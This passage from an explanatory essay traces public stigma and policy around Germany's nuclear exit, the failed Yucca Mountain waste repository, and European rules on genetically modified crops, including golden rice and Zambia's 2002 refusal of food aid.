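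On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following weeks. Although the accident had not made Germany's reactors any more dangerous, Merkel almost immediately suspended the extension of their operating lives and took eight older ones offline. Those eight never restarted, and that summer parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

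Merkel also appointed an Ethics Commission, which made the most careful case for the exit. Some members held that the harm from a nuclear disaster has no clear limit, so nobody can weigh it against other risks by multiplying the harm by its probability. Others were willing to compare risks but thought renewable power and lower consumption could replace the reactors at less risk. Both groups concluded that Germany should leave nuclear power within a decade.

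The second argument can be tested against what replaced the reactors. In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine learning model on hourly data about German power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices from 2010 to 2017 to predict what each plant would have produced had the reactors stayed open. They estimated that the closures lowered annual nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours, or 38%. Hard coal supplied an extra 28.5 terawatt-hours, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal.

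They then estimated the harm from the additional pollution.

| Effect of the exit, per year | Working paper's estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 1,100 more |
| Cost of those deaths | $8.7 billion |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion |
| Higher operating costs | $1.6 billion |
| Benefit from lower accident and waste costs | $0.2 billion |
| Net cost | $12.2 billion |

The death estimate is uncertain. When the researchers used readings from air monitors and counted only people within 20 kilometers of a fossil fuel plant, the estimated cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), used data through 2019 and put the total cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the estimated cost still came from air pollution deaths.

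Supporters of the exit point out that renewable power grew by far more than nuclear power shrank. Jarvis and colleagues answer that without the exit this growth would have replaced coal, whose output stayed roughly constant from 2010 to 2017. But the exit may have led Germany to build renewables faster. When the working paper allowed for that by assuming 30 terawatt-hours less renewable power if Germany had kept its reactors, its estimate of the exit's annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

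The working paper also calculated how likely a disaster would have to be for the exit to pay for itself. Using the highest estimate of Fukushima's cost, about $750 billion, and assuming that the exit removed reactors over 21 years, it found that the chance of an accident that size in Germany would have to be about one in three. If the exit cost only €3 billion a year, the low end of the published range, the chance would still have to be about one in ten. The researchers cite an estimate for the world's whole fleet that implies a chance of 1% or less in Germany. These figures greatly weaken the case made by the Ethics Commission members who compared risks, but not the case made by those who refused the comparison, because the calculation assumes that comparing risks is legitimate.

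Other estimates of the total harm vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) attributes about 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 5,800 deaths to the phase-out. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, counts 950 million tonnes and 24,000 deaths up to March 2026. In all of the estimates, the exit caused more pollution than it avoided.

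In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the exit. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that people can easily picture a reactor accident but can't trace a death from dirty air to a particular power station. The four companies that owned the reactors also had less reason to fight the exit because they owned coal and gas plants too. The working paper estimates that the exit raised operating profits at hard coal plants by 64% and at lignite plants by 17%.

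After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas supplies shrank, the German government kept the last three reactors open for an extra three and a half months. They closed on April 15, 2023. Public opinion had turned against the closure by then, but too late to change the law. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that week, 59% of Germans called the decision wrong.

### Whether the stigma faded

American support for nuclear power has risen and fallen several times since 1979. It reached 62% in Gallup's polls in 2010, but by 2016, 54% were opposed, as Common Dreams (2016) reported. Gallup (2019) found 49% on each side. By 2025 support was back to 61%. The Pew Research Center, which asks about building more plants, found 59% in favor in 2025, up from 43% in 2020.

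Energy needs explain part of this pattern. People support reactors more when they expect shortages, and IEEE Spectrum reports that 59% of Californians favored more nuclear power during the rolling blackouts of 2001. Climate change and the war in Ukraine have since given people new reasons to want electricity that does not depend on fossil fuels. The share of Americans who rate the plants' safety high also rose, from 35% in 1984 to 57% in 2021, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. Either the long record without a serious accident changed people's minds, or people who wanted the electricity came to see less danger in the plants, as the affect heuristic predicts. The polls are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but both are consistent with a stigma that weakens over decades and can return after an accident.

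The law has changed too. In 2024 the U.S. Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which requires the NRC to update its mission so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactor licenses within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. That kind of assumption underlies the estimate of 0.7 deaths at Three Mile Island. Congress has still not settled where to put the waste.

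Reactors can be expensive even where they are popular. Georgia's state government supported two new reactors at the Vogtle plant throughout construction, but they started up about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Reopening old plants has been easier. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until its owner shut it down in 2019, although its license lasted until 2034, according to Physics Today. Cheap natural gas had made many American reactors unprofitable. In 2024 the owner agreed to reopen the Three Mile Island reactor and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centers, which now face local opposition too.

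## The unbuilt nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain

After several years in a reactor, uranium fuel no longer produces power economically, but it stays dangerous for up to a million years. Plant operators first cool it in pools, where pumps circulate the water so that it does not boil away and expose the fuel. Later they move much of it into dry casks, heavy containers that stand outdoors inside a security perimeter and need no pumps (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States*, 2026).

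There is no known case of an American cask of spent fuel harming a member of the public. The argument for burying the fuel is about later centuries, because somebody has to guard, inspect and eventually replace the casks, and no institution has lasted as long as the danger will. Engineers design a deep repository to stay safe without caretakers. In Finland, workers will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters and leave them in tunnels 400 to 450 meters deep in bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). If a canister leaked, the radioactive material would still have to travel through the rock to reach anyone.

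Most American specialists agreed. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) quotes the physicist Harold Lewis calling the disposal of such waste "a non-risk." In 1990, a more cautious National Research Council board criticized the government for promising unattainable levels of safety on an unrealistic schedule, but it did not think the uncertainties were necessarily a reason to reject a repository. The case for burial was strong but never urgent, so burial was easy to postpone.

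### How the search narrowed to Nevada

In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to find places to bury spent fuel, on the understanding that the West and the East would each take a share. By 1986 the department had narrowed the western search to Nevada, Texas and Washington State and dropped the eastern search after protests there. In December 1987 Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain, a Nevada ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas, beside the site where the government tested nuclear weapons. The law, which Nevadans call the "Screw Nevada" bill, avoided the cost of studying all three sites. It also suited the speaker of the House, who came from Texas, and the majority leader, who came from Washington, while Nevada had only two representatives.

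Nevada has no commercial reactors, so part of its objection was about fairness and would have existed without stigma. In a 1989 national survey, 76% of respondents said a state that does not produce nuclear waste should not have to host it. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991) also reports that most people thought a single national repository was the least fair of five options.

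In June 1989 the Nevada legislature made it illegal to store high-level radioactive waste in the state. The governor told state agencies to disregard DOE's permit applications until the federal courts forced them to act.

### What people pictured

Nevada also paid for research on stigma. In *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, Slovic, Layman and colleagues (1991) studied whether a repository would drive away tourists, new residents and businesses. When they asked people directly, 41% said a repository 100 miles away would make a place less desirable for a convention, and 73% said it would make a place less desirable for raising a family. But people are poor at predicting their own behavior years ahead, so the researchers turned to word association.

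In 1988 interviewers telephoned about 800 residents of Phoenix, a major source of visitors to Las Vegas. Half of them heard the names of four cities and half the names of four states. Each person gave up to six thoughts about each place and rated them from +2 (very positive) to −2 (very negative). The researchers added up the ratings for each place. One person's ratings for San Diego, with thoughts including "good beaches" and "zoo," totaled 10. Denver totaled 1, Las Vegas (with "rowdy town" and "too much gambling") −7 and Los Angeles −9. The same person ranked the four cities in that order as places for a vacation.

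In the cities survey, the totals correctly predicted people's favorite vacation city 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They were about as accurate for jobs and retirement. Among about 400 corporate decision-makers, they correctly predicted the preferred place to open or expand a business 47% of the time.

These results might only show that people speak well of places they already like. To check, the researchers had one group of young adults in Oregon produce images and another group rate them, and the totals still predicted the first choice 66% of the time. They also reached about 260 of the Phoenix residents again 16 to 18 months later. The estimated chance that someone had vacationed in a state in the meantime rose from 7% for the lowest 1988 scores to 61% for the highest.

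Interviewers asked people what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. Over several surveys, 3,334 people gave exactly 10,000 answers, and the most common were "dangerous," "danger," "death" and "pollution." The word "safe" came up 37 times, and hardly anyone mentioned electricity. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people saw the repository the way they saw the waste, so they shunned a facility meant to protect them from it.

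There was much weaker evidence that people would associate these images with Nevada. About 10% of people in the states survey gave a nuclear image for Nevada, mostly of weapons testing, and 49% of them ranked it last of the four states for a vacation, compared with 27% of everyone else. That comparison is based on 39 people, and those who already disliked Nevada may have thought of bombs more readily. Of more than 1,500 images of Las Vegas, two were nuclear, although the government had been testing weapons nearby since 1951. People who knew about the planned repository were barely more likely to give a nuclear image than those who did not. Slovic and colleagues therefore inferred the economic harm from separate pieces of evidence and declined to estimate its size or probability.

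### The dispute over the predicted losses

William Metz, who doubted that fear of nuclear sites affects where people live or do business, worked at DOE's Argonne National Laboratory. In *Potential negative impacts of nuclear activities on local economies* (1994), he argued that opponents were using negative images to create "a powerful, emotional obstacle" to choosing a site, and that the predicted losses had not appeared. Las Vegas, for example, kept growing.

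Slovic and colleagues replied that there was no repository yet to cause losses. They expected harm only after events such as accidents, and most investors did not plan decades ahead. Their main study had compared people's images with their choices rather than relying on what people said they would do. Las Vegas had grown, but it might have grown faster without the project. They also pointed out that when the governor of Pennsylvania advised a small group to leave after the Three Mile Island accident, 144,000 people fled, 39% of those living within 15 miles.

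The reply answers Metz well, but it means that only building the repository could have tested the theory. The closest thing to a trial was the weapons test site, and Las Vegas grew rapidly near it. Slovic and colleagues had argued in 1991 that, unlike the secret underground explosions, tens of thousands of waste shipments would be public and visible. A later review, *Are Fear and Stigmatization Likely, and How Do They Matter?* (2001), judged the likelihood of the losses only qualitatively.

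The possibility of losses was enough to matter politically. Nevada's lawyers cited it repeatedly in their litigation against DOE. Casino owners, like homeowners near a landfill, had reason to worry about other people's fears whether or not they shared them.

### How the project ended

In 1989, 69% of Nevadans said they would vote against the repository, and by March 1991 this had risen to 80%. About 74% wanted the state to keep fighting the repository even if that meant turning down federal benefits.

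President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002. Nevada's governor vetoed it, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode the veto. DOE applied for a license in 2008, but by then Harry Reid of Nevada led the U.S. Senate. The Obama administration halted the project, citing the state's opposition, and Congress has given it no new money since the 2010 budget.

A federal court ordered the NRC in 2013 to spend its remaining Yucca Mountain funds on reviewing the application. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that NRC staff found the repository would meet all applicable standards. The staff still advised against authorizing construction until DOE had the necessary land and water rights and a supplement to its environmental study was finished. The staff's findings are good evidence that the site was acceptable, but they are not a final verdict, because no licensing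 board has ruled on Nevada's more than 200 objections, some of which concern how quickly water would corrode the containers. The first Trump administration asked for money to resume licensing three years in a row, and Congress refused each time.

### What the country has instead

American power plants held about 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel in May 2026, and the amount grows by about 2,200 tons a year. Counting military waste, the country stores high-level waste at 80 sites, and 26 of them no longer have a working reactor.

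The clearest harm so far is financial. Under contracts that DOE drew up in 1983, power companies paid fees and the department promised to begin taking their fuel by 1998. It has taken none, and the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University says the government is in breach. By September 30, 2025, taxpayers had paid the companies $12.2 billion in settlements and judgments. The government's liability is $44.5 billion, according to an opinion article published by Fox News that cites an audit for DOE's inspector general.

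The lack of a repository also hurt nuclear power. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste permanently, and several other states passed similar laws. Opposition to a repository in Nevada could therefore block reactors in other states.

Private companies tried to build temporary storage. The NRC licensed a site in Texas in 2021 and one in New Mexico in 2023, and both states objected. Texas passed a law against new storage facilities and won a ruling that canceled the Texas site's license. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in June 2025 because Texas had not been a party to the licensing proceeding. The developers reportedly still do not plan to build over the states' objections.

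### Trusted agencies or willing towns

Other repositories have got much further.

| Site | How it was chosen | Who could refuse | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Congress named it | The governor, subject to override by Congress | Unfunded since 2010 |
| Onkalo, Finland | A waste company studied several places | The local council | Licensed, not yet operating |
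| Forsmark, Sweden | A waste company chose between two competing towns | The local council, in nearly all circumstances | Under construction |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, New Mexico | Town leaders invited the federal government | Nobody outright, but the state won permit powers | Operating since 1999 |

One possible explanation is distrust of DOE. The department had given people reasons for distrust, including leaks at its weapons plants that would cost more than $150 billion to clean up. Among Nevadans who did not trust it to disclose accidents promptly, 85% to 90% would have voted against the repository, compared with 33% of the few who strongly trusted it. But dislike of the repository may have caused some of the distrust, and 65% of those who somewhat trusted DOE also opposed the repository.

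Finland's regulator seems to have earned trust by taking its time. Its review of the Onkalo repository began in May 2022, and the ministry repeatedly extended the original deadline of late 2023. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the government granted the license in October 2026, after the regulator found in August that the facility met the safety requirements. The regulator must still inspect the facility a final time before Posiva can bury any fuel.

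Trust does not easily explain why the New Mexico repository opened and Yucca Mountain did not, because DOE was responsible for both projects. The New Mexico site takes waste from nuclear weapons production, much of it contaminated tools, clothing and debris, but no spent fuel from power plants. Leaders in Carlsbad, a potash mining town, wanted the jobs and invited the government in the early 1970s. State officials were warier. They sued, and the state obtained independent technical review. Federal law also bars high-level waste from the site. In 2014 a drum burst underground and exposed about 20 workers to small doses of radiation. The site closed for nearly three years, then reopened with the town's support.

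The local councils in Finland and Sweden also agreed before construction. Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 for Onkalo in 2000. In Sweden, voters in the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected further studies in the 1990s, so the waste company left and concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants. Östhammar and Oskarshamn competed for the repository, and the company promised the loser the larger share of its local investment. Canada began in 2010 by inviting communities to come forward, and 22 did. The two remaining candidates voted in 2024 to go ahead, and the waste organization chose the site near Ignace, Ontario.

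A country can build a nuclear waste repository even if most people dread it, because the country needs only one or two places that want one. Even in Nevada, 14% said they would vote for Yucca Mountain.

Local support is not always enough, however. Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain lies, supported the licensing review, and local governments around Carlsbad backed the private storage site. In 1987 Congress created an office to find a volunteer community, but the governors of Wyoming and Utah blocked counties that had applied, and the office closed in 1995 without a site. In each case the state had not agreed to the project and could obstruct it. Finland and Sweden have no state governments, so a town's consent counts for more there.

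Choosing willing hosts therefore explains more of the difference than trust in the agency does, provided that the government with the power to obstruct is also willing. But trust affects willingness, because people are more likely to volunteer if they believe they can change their minds. In *Social Distrust*, written for a federal commission on nuclear waste, Tuler and Kasperson (2010) argue that abandoning a site when the community objects can build trust for the next attempt. They also think institutions can be designed to work while people still distrust them. They worry most that volunteering can steer waste toward poor and isolated communities, where compensation may look like a bribe.

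The second Trump administration is trying a version of this approach. In January 2026 DOE invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses," which could combine fuel factories with waste storage and disposal. Twenty-six applied. According to BNN Bloomberg's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026), the five finalists agreed to take waste from around the country in return for federal help with nuclear energy and the jobs it would bring. On December 3 DOE chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting agreements, as Patel (2026) reports in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*.

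These states have agreed to negotiate, which is easier than accepting a particular site, and opposition may grow once people learn which town would get the waste. Yucca Mountain is still the only place DOE may legally consider for a permanent repository. In August, Nevada's two senators prepared a bill to rule it out for good. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, describes the bill as in line with the White House's plan.

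## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetic engineering had safety rules before most people had heard of it. In 1973 the California researchers Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen spliced foreign DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it each time it divided. Other biologists worried that somebody might accidentally give a common bacterium a gene for a toxin or cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume them.

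The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976 that graded recombinant DNA experiments by hazard. The safest needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the most dangerous ones allowed needed a sealed laboratory with filtered air, and often a strain of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments outright, such as copying the gene for botulinum toxin. As evidence grew that laboratory strains were unlikely to spread, the NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 on, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

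The public got involved in one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the more hazardous experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976 and asked a panel of residents to study them. Early the next year the council let the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

The European rules for genetically modified crops that followed the protests of the late 1990s depended much more on the technique than the NIH guidelines had, and the EU did not substantially relax them until 2026. The NIH guidelines covered only one technique, and the scientists at Asilomar had left weapons, ethics and commercial ownership off the agenda. But the precautions in the guidelines depended on what an experiment could do, and the NIH could lower them when the evidence improved.

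### The turn of 1996 to 1999

Europe's first law on genetically modified organisms dates from 1990 and caused little controversy for several years. In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap paste made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well.

On March 20, 1996, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it gave people reason to doubt official assurances about food. Two weeks later the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its herbicide glyphosate. The first cargoes arrived that autumn. Only about 2% of the American crop was modified, but grain handlers had mixed it with the rest, and soy went into more than half of all processed foods. Shoppers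 who distrusted the regulators therefore had no easy way to avoid modified soy. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Cloning had no bearing on the safety of soybeans, but it strengthened the impression that biologists were tampering with nature, and "Frankenfood" became a popular insult for modified food.

Press coverage grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Opposition rose in nearly every EU country, usually by at least ten points.

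Governments acted before most companies did. Early in 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned an insect-resistant maize that the EU had just approved, and other countries followed with their own bans. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped modified ingredients in March 1998. In August of that year the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats in a study he had run. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the study flawed, but the story had already dominated British newspapers for weeks. In the spring of 1999 the other big supermarkets and food manufacturers also dropped modified ingredients.

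The EU approved its last genetically modified crop of the decade in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. Together they had enough votes to block them, and the resulting moratorium lasted until May 2004 although no legislature had passed it.

Activists also destroyed crops in the field. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and one British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 for security. Many attackers worked in secret because they wanted to make research expensive rather than win publicity. The attacks cannot explain the whole decline, because companies also had less reason to test crops that nobody would buy.

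### How much the protesters achieved

Protests against genetically modified food in the late 1990s were small, and none of the best-known ones drew tens of thousands of people. The industry also had far more money than its opponents. Sales of modified seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Yet opposition kept rising, even though Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

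Public opinion was already unfavorable in several of the countries that led the blockade, and the first national bans came before the supermarket campaign had succeeded. This suggests that campaigners alone did not turn the public against the crops. Mad cow disease probably damaged trust in food regulators more than any protest could have.

Protest better explains why the public mood turned into policy so quickly. Baumgartner and Jones's idea of policy venues fits this case. Each EU country could restrict a crop on its own territory, and a handful could block approvals for the whole EU, so campaigners needed to win over only the most receptive governments, several of which included Green parties. The resulting differences between national rules gave companies a reason to accept stricter rules across the EU. In the United States, three federal agencies made the important decisions, and campaigners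 with similar arguments achieved very little.

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro also point to the structure of the food business. A few large supermarket chains dominated the market in countries such as Britain, sold many products under their own names and competed for the same shoppers' trust. Replacing modified soy cost them little, and being the last chain to do so could cost them a great deal. Monsanto had thought of farmers as its customers and had hardly considered the people who would eat the crops. Campaigners therefore influenced Monsanto more effectively by going to its customers' customers, an approach that some AI campaigners have since studied.

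This evidence cannot show what would have happened without the protesters, because the beef scandal, the soybean shipments and the campaigns arrived within months of each other. Most plausibly, the scandal made some restriction likely, and the campaigns made it broad and brought it about quickly.

### Rules that ask how a plant was made

The moratorium ended when the EU wrote stricter law. Directive 2001/18 governs the release of modified organisms into the environment, and Regulation 1829/2003 governs modified food and animal feed. A company must submit safety studies, the European Food Safety Authority reviews them, and the member states vote. The states have almost never reached the required majority for or against a crop, so the decision usually falls to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The company must also label the product and be able to trace it. Since 2015 governments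 have been able to ban an approved crop from their fields without giving a safety reason, and 17 countries have done so across their whole territory.

The directive defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genes people have altered in a way that does not happen through natural mating or recombination. This rule is process-based, meaning that it applies because of the technique used to make a product, whatever the product's properties. The directive exempts mutation breeding, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause many random genetic changes in seeds or cells and keep the useful mutants. Lawmakers thought its long record of safe use justified the exemption.

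Canada uses a product-based rule, meaning that a product's properties or risks trigger regulation, whatever technique made it. A plant with a trait that is new to Canada and could affect safety must pass an assessment, even if the breeder got the trait by ordinary crossing.

Plants can be made tolerant of imidazolinone herbicides either by mutation or by inserting a gene. These herbicides kill plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. If one building block of the enzyme changes from serine to asparagine at position 653, the herbicide no longer binds well and the plant survives. In the 1980s, researchers in Canada treated oilseed rape cells with a chemical that causes mutations and selected plants that tolerated the herbicide, some of which had this change. Later, the German company BASF and Brazil's agricultural research agency produced a soybean with the same change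 in the same enzyme by inserting a gene from thale cress, a small weed.

European farmers can plant the mutant oilseed rape without approval under the laws on genetically modified organisms. BASF applied in 2009 only to import its genetically modified soybean, and got permission in 2015. Canadian regulators assessed the mutant oilseed rape in 1995, the same year they assessed the first herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape made by gene transfer.

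The main danger from herbicide-tolerant crops is the same however breeders make them. Farmers who spray one herbicide year after year select for weeds that survive it, and the crop can become a weed in the next season. In 1998 a field in Alberta contained oilseed rape plants that had acquired tolerance to three herbicides by crossing with nearby plants. Two of the tolerances came from genetic modification and the third from mutation breeding.

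One argument for a process-based rule is that gene transfer can put a protein into a food that never contained it. In the 1990s a seed company abandoned a soybean carrying a Brazil nut gene after finding that it could provoke reactions in people allergic to the nuts. A product-based rule would also have covered that soybean, because the protein was new to soy. Another argument is that a technique is easier to identify than a "new" trait. Canadian breeders complain that they cannot always tell which plants need an assessment.

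The European rules probably prevented little harm to health. The US National Academies' 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops* reviewed about 900 studies and found no evidence that food from the modified crops on the market was riskier than other food. It did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem in farming. Europe has avoided some of that problem in its own fields, where farmers grow a single modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, on roughly 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million hectares of modified crops in the United States. But Europe imports tens of millions of tons of soy a year for its farm animals, most of it modified, and the weeds grow in the exporting countries. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 analysis of 147 studies found that farmers who adopted modified crops used 37% less pesticide on average, with the largest reductions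 from insect-resistant plants. European farmers have mostly gone without these reductions.

### Why medicine mostly escaped

Diabetics have injected insulin from genetically modified microbes since 1982, and few people in Europe now object. Producing human insulin this way involves transferring a gene from one species to another (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*), and the European public rejected that kind of transfer in food.

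The social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues used a survey from late 1996 to compare attitudes across the EU to six uses of biotechnology. People said whether each use was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. Medicines and genetic tests got strong support, and genetically modified food got less. Perceived risk was a poor predictor of support. People accepted some risk if they thought a use was worthwhile and morally acceptable, but those with moral doubts tended to oppose it whatever they thought of its risks and usefulness.

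This result fits the history of the soybean, which simplified weed control for farmers but offered shoppers no benefit they could see. A medical purpose was not always enough to win people over, however. The same survey found weak support for transplanting organs from modified animals into people, which could save lives but raised strong moral objections.

Medicines made with genetic modification also met opposition in some places at first. In the 1980s the German company Hoechst built a plant near Frankfurt to make insulin with modified bacteria. Local opponents fought it, and in 1989 a court stopped it because Germany had no law permitting such production. Hoechst did not start regular production until 1998, and in the meantime German patients used insulin that foreign companies had made in the same way. The opposition eventually weakened because the benefit to patients was clear.

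Medical and agricultural uses also differ in hazard, regardless of public feeling. The microbes that make insulin stay in a steel tank and the patient receives a purified protein, whereas a crop grows in the open and can cross with its relatives. That argument is weaker for vaccines and gene therapies that contain modified viruses, which fall under the European rules on modified organisms. In July 2020 the EU suspended some of those requirements so that trials of COVID-19 vaccines could start sooner, but it has made no comparable exception for food.

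### Golden rice

If visible benefits protect a technology, modified crops that help poor people should be easier to defend than herbicide-tolerant soy. Golden rice tested this idea. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, announced that they had given rice the genes to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and that about half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

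In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow golden rice commercially. The country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit on April 17, 2024. The farmers' network Masipag, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others had asked for a writ of kalikasan, which Philippine courts can issue to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court also halted an insect-resistant eggplant and, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, told the developers to stop growing and testing both crops.

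In August 2024 the judges dropped one part of the order because it might have violated due process. They kept the ban on commercial planting, citing the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reports. No food, including ordinary rice, could meet that standard. PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine variety, appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025).

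The outcome depended on the venue. The same Supreme Court had stopped field trials of modified crops in 2015, then reversed itself in 2016 because the permits had expired. Meanwhile, the country's regulators kept approving crops. In June 2026 they cleared another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc. Masipag objected again, citing weak safeguards and the threat to crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

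Estimates of the harm from delaying golden rice depend on how much of the delay they attribute to its opponents. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India alone had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002. Their figure assumes that golden rice could have been ready in 2002, which is doubtful. The first version made little beta-carotene, researchers improved it only in 2005, and a later line yielded less grain than ordinary rice in field trials. Nobody has shown in a large population that golden rice reduces blindness. Vitamin capsules and more varied diets have reduced vitamin A deficiency, although neither reaches every child. Even so, the likely benefit of golden rice was large and its known hazards were small, so stopping it because of uncertainty was a poor decision.

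### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002, drought and failed harvests left millions of people in southern Africa short of food. The United States sent maize through the World Food Programme, much of it from genetically modified varieties that Americans had eaten for years. Several governments accepted the maize on condition that it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia, where more than two million people needed aid, refused it even milled, and President Levy Mwanawasa called it "poison."

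Zambia's government also gave other reasons for refusing the modified maize. Officials said that Zambians eat maize at nearly every meal, so tests on people who eat little of it might not apply to them. They also feared that farmers would plant some of it, that it would spread, and that European buyers would then refuse Zambian produce. A group of Zambian scientists visited South Africa, Europe and the United States that September and advised the government to keep refusing. United Nations agencies said the maize was unlikely to harm anyone who ate it.

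The fear about exports was at least partly reasonable. European supermarkets were promising shoppers that their food was free of modified ingredients, and suppliers could not know how strictly they would apply that promise. Stigma in rich countries could therefore influence a government whose people were hungry, even if that government thought the food was safe, much as tourists' fears mattered to casino owners in Nevada. But the risk to exports did not require a ban on milled maize, which could not grow or cross with other plants, so Zambia's decision also depended on the health claim.

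Aid agencies found other grain for Zambia, and the next harvest was good. There is no reliable count of the deaths the refusal caused, and there may have been few, but people went without food that was already stored in the country.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization over the European moratorium on approving genetically modified crops and the national bans on them. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had unduly delayed approvals and that the bans lacked a proper risk assessment. By then the moratorium was over, and the ruling did little to put modified food back on European shelves.

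### Who controls the seed

Many opponents worried less about being poisoned than about the institutions behind modified crops. In a 2001 study for the European Commission, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran discussion groups in five European countries. Participants did not demand zero risk, but they asked who had decided to develop the crops, who would profit, and why nobody had told them earlier. Some of what scientists called irrational fear was therefore a judgment about institutions, which better safety studies could not address.

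The most concrete of these objections concerned control of seed. Companies patent modified traits, and farmers who buy the seed usually sign away the right to save and replant it. In 2004 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the farmer Percy Schmeiser had infringed Monsanto's patent by saving and planting seed that he knew or should have known contained its gene, although he owed the company nothing. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, after it caused an outcry. Four companies now supply about half of the world's commercial seed. After the Philippine ruling, PAN Asia Pacific's *Court Victory Vs. Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines ‘inspiring’* called such crops "profit-driven."

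That complaint applies less to golden rice than to soybeans, because the patent holders let poor farmers grow and replant golden rice without paying. Safety approval was a poor way to settle a dispute about ownership. The studies required for approval cost millions of dollars per crop, which a company like Monsanto can afford and a university or small breeder usually cannot. Opponents who wanted to limit the power of seed companies helped create a rule that kept smaller competitors out. Patent or competition law would have addressed the complaint directly, but campaigners had much less chance of changing either.

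### The new rules for gene-edited plants

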